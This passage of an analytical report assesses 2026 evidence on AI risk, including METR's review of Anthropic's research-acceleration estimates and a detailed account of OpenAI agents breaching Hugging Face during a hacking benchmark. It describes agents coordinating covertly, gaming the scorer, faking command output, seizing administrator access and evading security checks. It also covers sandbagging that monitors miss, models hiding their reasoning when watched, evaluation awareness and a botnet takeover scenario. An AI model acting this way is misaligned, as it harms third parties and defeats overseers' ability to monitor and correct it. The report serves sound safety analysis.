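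On that description, only the speed-up that AI causes counts, whereas METR's 1.9 includes all causes. If AI accounts for 80% of the gain above the old rate, it contributes a speed-up of 1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1), or about 1.7. The same calculation for METR's other figures gives some results above the threshold and some below it.

| METR's figure | Total acceleration | Acceleration from AI alone |
|---|---|---|
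| Lowest across analysis choices | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Lower end of the 95% interval | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Central estimate | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Upper end of the 95% interval | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Highest across analysis choices | 2.9 | 2.5 |

The total would have to reach 2.25 before AI's part reached 2. That is well inside METR's interval, so we can't tell from the data whether Anthropic has crossed a twofold threshold. The 80% is also uncertain. Researchers already used coding assistants during the earlier period, in 2024 and 2025, so a comparison with no AI at all would produce a higher figure.

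Anthropic's public August report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. The central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

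METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. Risk could be low even if the models had crossed the threshold, because an early-warning threshold is supposed to come before the danger and people at Anthropic still directed the research.

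METR had been more critical in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). The report relied partly on a survey with too few people and poorly framed questions. It also left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long before automating it completely, which is close to what METR later found.

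Estimates rose through the autumn. The September system card for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi, and the card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, put it at 1.7. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku card's because it includes newer, unreleased models. METR's Ajeya Cotra read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. She was not speaking for the whole team.

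McCandlish replied on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood in relation to its policy.

The difference between 1.9 and 2.1 hardly matters for safety, but it affects what Anthropic has committed to do. Rodriguez explains that by the time the company reaches the threshold, it plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. The best estimates are so close to the threshold, and so uncertain, that it would be prudent for Anthropic to act as if it had crossed it, as it already does with uncertain results in biology.

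### Whether the acceleration will feed on itself

A company that improves its models twice as fast as before has started a runaway process only if each improvement speeds up research by more than the next improvement gets harder.

Suppose that doubling some measure of capability takes 12 months, and that each doubling makes research twice as fast. If each new doubling needs one and a half times as much research as the last, the second takes 9 months and the third takes less than 7. If this pattern continued forever, the total time for all the doublings, including the first, would approach 48 months. That is impossible in practice, so the process would run into some other limit within that time. If the second doubling instead needs two and a half times as much research as the first, it takes 15 months, and progress slows even though AI is doing more of the work.

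METR saw no sign of bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders cannot estimate which side of the line Anthropic's research is on.

thezvi considers a naive extrapolation alarming enough, since it puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also cites Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's internal figures and found Claude leading research at the company by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. These projections assume that the last parts of the job will be no harder to automate than the first. That seems doubtful, because choosing which experiments are worth running is less well specified than coding, and METR's evidence is mostly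 about well-specified tasks.

Anthropic's employees told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and that few of its contributions were fully autonomous. But METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. Less is known about other companies. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, but METR has not published a comparable study of OpenAI's progress.

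Even without a runaway process, faster research makes oversight harder. If research moves twice as fast, capabilities advance as much during a three-month safety check as they used to in six months. A company could speed up its checks or delay using a new model in its own research, but delaying would give up some of the speed that makes the model valuable.

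## Reading the evidence on what models do without being asked

A model that can hack or do research is dangerous by itself only if it uses those abilities in ways nobody wants. Until this year, most evidence of such behaviour came from invented scenarios. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company, during a test. Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August: OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research.

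### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. It had switched off its cyber classifiers to see the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents that joined the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The research model was about the same size as Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

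Many of the 898 tasks were unintentionally impossible, and 198 have never been solved by any model. Agents given impossible tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but on 8 July the agents found they could leave each other messages in a shared service that supplied software packages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

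Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about the benchmark and concluded that the scorer, the program that grades them, would also check how they got each answer, so they spent days trying to fool that check. According to METR, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers.

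This effort led to the attack, because agents hoped Hugging Face held records that would show how the scorer worked. After one of them found a way in on 11 July, hundreds dropped their other projects, and about 700 eventually took part. METR used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period. The model classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. Agents could have several motives, and METR did not have time to check the classifications closely.

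According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused the accounts and computing resources of other companies' customers. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace credentials, but found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. Safeguards on some commercial AI models misclassified its investigators as attackers and blocked them, so they used an open-weight Chinese model instead. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, though its chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

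OpenAI did not stop the attack. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running, including all the main coordinators METR identified, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July.

By then there had been a second break-in, on 19 July. Agents running a different unreleased model regained administrator access to the shared service using keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. That day, agents also gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI says the second model came from the same family as Astra but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour.

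METR's three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of this material, although Sol had taken part in the attack. METR caught these agents making mistakes and could not rule out that they had lied. Its counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable, because it could match a sample of the messages to the agents that wrote them, but its conclusions about motive are less so.

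### The other incidents of 2026

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during evaluations it had set up incorrectly, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

AISI had a similar problem during its cyber testing. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, so about 8% of runs were affected. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 14%. The actions were also clustered, averaging almost two per affected run, so a model that crosses one boundary may be more likely to cross another.

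In September AISI reported on a simulation that gave a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra the opportunity to attack systems outside its assignment. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install.

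The percentages count only completed attacks, and Astra is a much better hacker than Sol, so the almost fivefold gap between them may not reflect an equally large difference in their inclination to misbehave. Sol may have made other attempts that failed, which its 6.3% would not include. Astra's higher figure does mean that it is more dangerous if someone runs it without safeguards, whether the cause is greater skill or a stronger tendency to misbehave.

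Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in OpenAI's internal tests, and that OpenAI shelved the model's planned October release. The failure is of the same general kind as in the other cases, and is evidence that OpenAI had not solved the problem two months after the Hugging Face attack.

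In the Hugging Face case, most agents never found the message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the 1,200 that used the board were at most 6% of them, assuming there were at least 20,000. But of the 533 agents that METR counted as active on the board when the attack took off, more than 90% joined the attack. A test of one agent working alone would have missed this tendency to go along with other agents.

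### Careless set-ups

One explanation is that the people running the tests are mostly to blame. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, removed the usual safeguards and connected all the agents to a service that did not isolate its users from one another. Anthropic's evaluations were also misconfigured.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also had warnings, several of which it missed and failed to act on. During training in May, agents were already leaving each other messages and getting onto the internet, and an internal team noticed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation but decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. In early July agents overloaded the shared service, and OpenAI discovered that they had taken administrator control of it. The company fixed the flaws it had found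 and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the new message board appeared the next day.

The best support for this explanation is an experiment that OpenAI ran afterwards. When it gave models the software and standing instructions that it uses in its products, their tendency to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also found that a second model it uses to review risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough at scale. If 5% of unprotected runs went wrong, for example, it would leave 500 bad runs in every million.

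Carelessness explains how the agents were able to attack, but not why they did. ExploitGym's instructions limited them to the specified flaw, and many wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One acknowledged this and continued because its task was impossible and other agents were doing it.

Companies also cannot count on eliminating such mistakes. OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every problem has a legitimate solution. A model that behaves well only when every task is solvable and every barrier holds will therefore sometimes behave badly.

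### Agents that overreach

Another explanation is that the agents were trying too hard to complete their assigned task. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Fortune's July article described agents looking for answers to the benchmark. METR later found that they were mainly trying to understand the scorer, which is a different immediate aim but still connects the attack to the test.

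OpenAI's training records show a plausible cause for this behavior. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular update time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent gave itself full control of the machine and used it to change the time, and training rewarded this too. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during part of one training run that contributed to the research model.

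Evidence from the attack fits the same pattern. Tasks that no model has solved made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to end up on the board. If the agents' only goal had been to attack Hugging Face, the difficulty of their tasks should have made less difference.

Anthropic says its models have also taken misaligned actions to try to complete difficult tasks, according to a news story on Webull.

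Some of the agents' behavior doesn't fit the simplest version of this explanation, in which each agent is only trying to pass its own task. Many shared discoveries that didn't improve their own scores. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail, because the results might help others. An agent with a large remaining budget agreed to give up its run after others urged it to sacrifice itself.

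OpenAI's explanation is that it had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and they extended the habit to any channel they could find. The agents may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions. That makes overreach harder to predict, because an agent can adopt the aims of a group it was never supposed to communicate with.

### Early signs of seeking power

The most worrying explanation is that the agents wanted access and control for themselves. METR classified 66 of the 100 agents as interested in shared infrastructure or credentials for broad use. One reasoned that generic capabilities could be useful to its peers. Others passed their notes to successors when their runs were about to end, so that work continued after any one agent stopped.

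The agents also acted deceptively, inserting faked output into the record of their own commands in about 7% of the transcripts. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human to what was going on, and none did. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it.

But the deception had a narrow purpose. In the cases METR examined, agents tampered with transcripts to fool the automated scorer, and they said so openly in their written reasoning. They often planned how to evade automated security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they planned to evade people. In the clearest examples, agents put innocuous labels on malicious changes to Hugging Face's code.

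Some agents also showed restraint. One proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, and another vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get past security. A third avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. This restraint rarely changed the course of the attack, but an attacker willing to do anything for power would presumably not have shown it.

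The agents' willingness to end their own runs is strong evidence against self-preservation by individual agents. It is weaker evidence against power-seeking by the group, because each agent was one of many copies of the same model or a closely related one, and a group can accumulate power even as individual members stop running. The group's large projects were all attempts to pass a test, which is better evidence against group power-seeking.

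Experiments with invented scenarios offer some support for the worry that models will go beyond their assigned tasks. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which models from several companies, acting as agents, covertly changed code or mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. The researchers built the scenarios to look for bad behaviour, so the results show that it is possible but not how common it is.

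Overreach explains the most evidence from the Hugging Face attack, and careless set-ups explain why the attack went so far. There is little sign that the agents wanted power for its own sake, but this is only partly reassuring because instrumental convergence does not require such a desire. The 700 agents that broke into a company in July did so because access might help them pass a test.

### What evidence would tell these explanations apart

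Researchers could compare the explanations by changing one condition at a time.

| Experiment | If careless set-ups are to blame | If agents overreach | If agents seek power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give agents solvable tasks in a well-sealed environment | The behaviour almost disappears | It falls, but returns when tasks get hard | It continues wherever there is an opportunity |
| State clearly which systems are off limits | It stops | It becomes rarer, except when agents are stuck | Agents hide it better |
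| Let agents pass the task but keep the access they gained | They leave the access alone | They leave the access alone | They keep using it or extend it |
| Retrain a model without rewarding cheating | Little changes | It falls sharply | It may persist |

The third experiment would be the most informative about power-seeking. During the attack, the agents never believed they had secured a pass, so nobody knows what they would have done with their access afterwards. Even a good result would need careful interpretation, because models may behave better when they recognise a test.

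After every serious incident, METR wants independent investigators to examine questions such as whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, according to The Decoder. METR's own investigation at OpenAI covered neither question. OpenAI has since encrypted the research model and barred even its own researchers from using it. That is a sensible precaution, but it rules out the most direct experiments.

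### Amodei's inference

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), considers the attack a warning about what more capable models could do. He accepts that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but argues that a swarm with a similar level of misalignment and greater capabilities "could have caused catastrophic damage". He worries that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

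He wrote this in September, so the period runs from March to September 2027. The argument depends on several premises, and the evidence for them varies greatly.

| Premise | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A large group of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack | Observed |
| Less severe incidents happened at other companies | Observed, including at Anthropic |
| Models are rapidly becoming better at hacking | Measured, mostly in simulations |
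| More capable models will be similarly misaligned | Extrapolated from mixed evidence |
| Such a swarm would have a reason to build a botnet | Extrapolated |
| Companies would fail to contain it | Extrapolated from this year's failures |
| The damage would reach hundreds of billions of dollars | Extrapolated |

The premise about capability has held up well since September. Two Astra models have now solved AISI's Zero Energy range, which GPT-5.6 Sol failed to solve. A group of Astra agents that behaved like the July agents would almost certainly be harder to stop.

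It is less clear that misalignment will stay the same. AISI's simulation and the failures of GPT-6.1 Astra suggest that OpenAI's newer models still exceed their permitted limits. Anthropic's figures are more encouraging, since Mythos 5.2 broke out of its sandbox far less often than Mythos 5. OpenAI has also been changing its training and security since July. But Amodei's inference requires only one company to fail, because a single badly behaved swarm would be enough.

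The weakest part of the argument is the step from misbehaviour to a worldwide botnet. The July agents used a hijacked computing environment as a base for their attack, but they had no apparent need for millions of machines. A future swarm might need that many if its task rewarded more computing power or it had to survive attempts to shut it down.

The amount of damage is also uncertain. If cleaning up each infected machine cost $1,000, a botnet would have to infect 200 million machines to do $200 billion of damage. It could do the same damage with far fewer if it disrupted payment systems or factories. But the agents would have to cause that disruption, deliberately or by accident, and at least one agent in July avoided actions that would have disrupted Hugging Face.

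Amodei presents this as a worry and gives no probability. His argument is a reasonable case that the limited harm in July is a poor guide to the harm a similar failure could do next year. It is much weaker as a forecast of catastrophe by September 2027, because several uncertain things would have to go wrong together.

### How Anthropic rates the risk

Anthropic also publishes a formal judgement of the risk from misalignment in its own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the risk of "misaligned autonomous actions that substantially contribute to later catastrophic outcomes", and judges it very low but not fully negligible for the company's models of summer 2025.

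On this definition, the rating measures how likely a model's actions are to lead to a catastrophe, not how often it misbehaves. A model that regularly breaks rules could get a lower rating than one that rarely does, if its actions were less likely to end in catastrophe. Safeguards also affect the rating, because Anthropic assesses them alongside the model. "Very low" and "low" do not by themselves correspond to any particular probability.

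Anthropic called the risk from Opus 4.6 very low but not negligible. In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) also described the risk from Mythos Preview as "very low", but higher than for previous models. Anthropic soon clarified that some of its statements about future risk covered only failures like those it had already found in Mythos Preview. In July, it rated the risk from Opus 5 "very low" as well.

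Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 5.5 "low" in September, one step worse than its earlier rating. But it had already made that change on 14 August, in a risk report covering the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That period ended before Opus 5 came out, so the higher rating can't be a reaction to Opus 5.5 alone. It probably reflects a reassessment of evidence about models Anthropic already had. The company had disclosed the three break-ins by its own models two weeks before the report.

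The results Anthropic published in November for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are mixed. Sandbox-breaking fell sharply, which removes one of the main reasons for concern if the drop carries over to ordinary use. But both models often suspected that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may exist only in tests. The results are therefore too uncertain to justify returning to a rating of "very low", especially since the new models are better at hacking than the ones Anthropic rated in August.

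## How far to trust a result, and what probability it supports

A model's success on a dangerous-capability test is stronger evidence than a failure. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the skill, or its testers may have given it poor tools, too little time or an unhelpful prompt. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations can put a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. They wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, but at least one large developer agrees on this point. OpenAI describes its capability results for GPT-6 Astra as a lower bound, because different prompts, further training or longer runs could reveal more ability.

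Tests of tendency have the same asymmetry. One clear case of sabotage shows that a model will sometimes commit sabotage, while a clean record shows only that it didn't do so under the test conditions. In one of Apollo Research's exercises, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. It falsified nothing in 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained the harm that false data would do. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate is then probably below 0.015%, but only for runs with that sort of prompt. Wording can matter a great deal. In one version of AISI's simulated hacking tasks, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out.

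If several skilled teams with good tools and plenty of computing power all fail to get a model to do something, the model most likely can't do it. A failure after a few days of testing is much weaker evidence of that.

Successes can also mislead, though less often. In one ExploitBench task, Astra couldn't exploit the browser flaw OpenAI had described to it. It then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead, so its success came partly from memory. In a protein-binding test, some interim models worked out from the name of a software setting that only one of the five candidates was correct. OpenAI has since retired that test.

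### Abilities that testers miss

Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one common type of flaw in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. When researchers on the Naptime project gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on its first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart cite this as their main example. They thought it might become easier to elicit the abilities of later models, which developers train to use tools, but they called this very uncertain.

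Refusals also hide abilities. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Astra scored 63%, well below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning mark. But it had refused many questions, and when OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The true figure is probably between the two. An attacker who got past the refusals would have access to the model's full ability, so the lower score is the wrong one for judging danger.

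The amount of elicitation needed depends on the kind of risk. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers only have to be better than attackers at bringing out dangerous abilities. Testers can have advantages, such as a version of the model without refusals or permission to train it for the dangerous task. They lose those advantages if attackers steal the weights or the developer publishes them, and testers may never match a government's resources. For the risk that a model causes harm on its own initiative, the standard is much higher, because a misaligned model might be better at using its own abilities than any tester is at finding them.

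### Tests at their ceiling

A test stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. OpenAI retired two of its older hacking tests for this reason before it assessed Astra, and it is considering retiring two of the four biology tests it uses for its High rating. METR and AISI have had the same problem with their time horizons.

When a model scores at a test's ceiling, the result can confirm that the model has passed a capability threshold, but not by how much. The test also can't show whether a new model is more capable than the last one, which a company often needs to know when deciding whether its existing safeguards are enough. Harder tests solve the problem for a while, but nobody has years of experience with a new test, so it's difficult to say what score should cause alarm. For three new biology tests, OpenAI set provisional thresholds after internal discussions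 and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below all three, but how reassuring that is depends on how sound the thresholds are.

### Deliberate underperformance

Evaluators call it sandbagging when a model does worse on a test than it could, either because a person told it to or for reasons of its own. In 2025, Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reported that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities that would help it achieve a long-term goal. The scenarios were invented, and strongly worded goals in the instructions greatly influenced the model's deceptive behaviour.

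OpenAI tested whether it would notice Astra sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on an evaluation. It told Astra to do badly on WMDP, the quiz on weapons-related knowledge, and Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then had another model read Astra's reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When the instructions also told Astra to avoid detection, this monitor caught less than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all cases for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if Astra tried to sandbag covertly.

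That is a serious weakness in the tests, but it isn't evidence that Astra sandbags on its own initiative. Sandbagging also undermines only reassuring results. It gives some reason to doubt the low scores that kept Astra below Critical in biology, but no reason to doubt its Critical rating in cybersecurity, because a model cannot fake the ability to break into a hardened network.

Developers can try to remove sandbagging by training the model on examples of good performance. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this works only where people have such examples. It would not help with a kind of attack that no human has thought of.

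### Models that recognise tests

Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, as its most aligned model so far. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Apollo, which tested the model, could not rule out that its low deception rates were partly due to evaluation awareness. Anthropic still considered the model safe, but took the finding as an urgent sign that its tests needed to be more realistic.

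Making tests more realistic may not be a lasting solution, because a newer model may detect a test that an older one did not. OpenAI published a report on the problem, *How we measure alignment*, on 3 December 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), each generation of OpenAI's models has been better at detecting tests. They detect inconsistent replies from simulated tools, artificial data and obstacles that look deliberately placed.

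*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared how six models behaved in a test called Respecting Warnings and at similar moments in real, anonymised coding work. In the test, a model meets a barrier, such as a message denying it access, and passes if it doesn't try to get round it. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by between 10 and 37 percentage points. They mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs and 5% to 23% of the real cases. In this case, the result was the opposite of the usual worry, which is that a model will behave better when it knows it is being tested.

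The results depended on what the model thought the test was for. Models that correctly guessed the purpose passed 61% of the time. Those that thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they were reading passed only 23% of the time, presumably because they took the warning for a trick and ignored it. Hsu and Arnesen then told models that they were being evaluated, which made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose shifted their scores substantially in opposite directions.

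The study is good evidence that awareness of being tested can make a model look worse than it is. However, the tests only roughly matched the real cases, and the stakes were mostly low. A model that was hiding a serious conflict with its developer would have much more reason to behave well in a test, and the study doesn't show whether any current model would do that.

The measurements of awareness are themselves unreliable. Evaluators mostly count how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning, so they miss cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't write that down. Anthropic admits in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The figures also depend on the test. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Apollo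 measured 43% for a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% for its successor, Sol. In the tests Apollo later ran on Astra, GPT-5.5's figure was 28%.

### What Apollo said about Astra

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours said on its podcast that Astra could tell it was being tested around half the time, and that OpenAI released it even though the testers "couldn't tell whether Astra was safe". OpenAI's system card supports the first claim with some qualifications. In six environments that Apollo designed to provoke deception and sabotage, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest level of reasoning effort and in 50.6% at the highest. The rate was 9.6% when OpenAI simulated ordinary coding work by its own employees.

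The claim that nobody could tell whether Astra was safe is stronger than what Apollo concluded. Apollo had three days to test the model, with access to its reasoning for only two of them. It said that because of the high awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". That judgement covers only Apollo's own results, and the card doesn't record any advice from Apollo against releasing Astra.

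OpenAI also ran Astra and Sol on 54,218 past coding tasks from inside the company, and an automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's. Awareness of being tested doesn't seem to explain the difference, because Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI left out every task on which either model had mentioned a test. The simulation was also fairly realistic. When a model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, and it would choose a perfect imitation 50% of the time.

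But the monitor relied largely on the models' written reasoning, and Astra's reveals less than Sol's. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from the monitor missing more misbehaviour. Even the measured rate of 0.06% would produce about 630 serious flags per million tasks. The simulation is decent evidence that Astra misbehaves less than Sol in everyday work, but weak evidence of how it would act in rare, high-stakes situations.

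### Reasoning that reveals less

Developers have relied on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, partly because models were bad at disguising it. *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* (Shivam, March 2026) describes a study in which 13 models tried to follow instructions about how their reasoning should look, such as avoiding certain words. The best of them succeeded about 15% of the time.

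On reasoning of around a thousand tokens, Astra followed such instructions 61% of the time, compared with 16% for Sol and 2% for GPT-5.5. It can also solve longer problems without writing out any reasoning. AISI gave models competition maths problems and made them answer immediately. The problems that Astra solved half the time would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

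In the experiment with the most troubling result, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Nobody asked Astra to hide anything, but it wrote out much less of its reasoning, and the monitor missed some attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack.

Developers still have a good way to catch obviously harmful actions. It works less well for sandbagging or subtly poor research, which can look like honest mistakes and which only the model's reasoning would reveal. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide long, complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text, which limits what it could plan undetected. If later models lose more of this transparency, a clean result will be weaker evidence than the same result today.

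### Who does the testing, and when

Most published results come from the company that made the model. That company chooses the tests, sets the thresholds and decides what to publish. It can give a misleading impression without lying if it investigates bad results more thoroughly than good ones. Companies also have some interest in making their models sound powerful, so their reports may overstate capability even as they understate risk.

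Outside testers help, but they depend on the company for access and permission to publish, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. AISI ran out of time to test how well monitors can follow OpenAI's Astra when it works as an agent. OpenAI made Astra's card less confident six days after releasing the model, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

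In September OpenAI wrote that decisions about the pace of AI development need evidence that people outside the companies "can examine for themselves" (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). In November the research organisation Transluce said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff would spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing the company's internal alignment tests. That review could show whether the tests detect behaviour such as deception, which would be more useful than another set of scores.

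Testing before release can prevent misuse by customers, because the company can still withhold the model. It may come too late to prevent harm a model causes on its own initiative, since the model can act during training or internal use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so no pre-release check would have covered them. OpenAI now requires Astra models to pass alignment tests before employees can use them widely as coding agents. This covers part of the period before release, but not the training run that precedes the tests.

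Barnett and Thiergart add that a test of today's model is a poor guide to the next one. Companies hope a milder ability will appear before the dangerous one, but the two could appear together, or the gap could be shorter than the time between tests. In their earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), they proposed that regulators make developers state and defend every such assumption. That seems sensible even to someone who doesn't share their wider pessimism, because a reader can't otherwise tell how much of a company's conclusion comes from its tests.

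### How much a pass should change one's mind

A made-up example shows how evaluation awareness weakens the evidence from a test. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is seriously misaligned. An aligned model passes a behaviour test 95% of the time. A misaligned model passes 30% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test, and 95% of the time if it does.

This example assumes that a model has a 20% chance of being misaligned before it is tested. An aligned model passes 95% of the time. A misaligned model passes 30% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test, and 95% of the time if it does. If it never recognises the test, the chance that a model which passed is misaligned is (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.95), or about 7%. If it recognises the test half the time, a misaligned model passes 62.5% of the time, and the chance rises to about 14%.

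| How often the model recognises the test | Chance of misalignment after a pass | Chance of misalignment after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 7% | 78% |
| Half the time | 14% | 65% |
| Always | 20% | 20% |

A fail changes the estimate far more than a pass does, even if the model often recognises that it is being tested. If it always recognises the test, neither result changes the estimate.

Repeating the test helps only if the model might recognise it one time and not the next. In that case, five passes in a row would reduce the 20% to about 3%. But if there is a 50% chance that the model recognises every test of this design and a 50% chance that it recognises none, five passes would reduce the figure only to about 11%, and a thousand more would hardly lower it further. Testers would learn more from a few very different tests than from many similar ones.

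The final probability also depends heavily on the starting estimate. If a model recognises that it is being tested half the time, passing one test lowers a sceptic's estimate from 2% to 1.3% and a pessimist's from 50% to 40%, so tests like this can't settle a disagreement that large.

None of these inputs comes from a real model. The example treats misalignment as all or nothing. It also assumes that awareness helps a misaligned model pass, but Hsu and Arnesen found that awareness sometimes makes models fail. Apollo's figure of about half can't simply replace the one in the table, because a model that mentions a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour.

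### How uplift adds up over several steps

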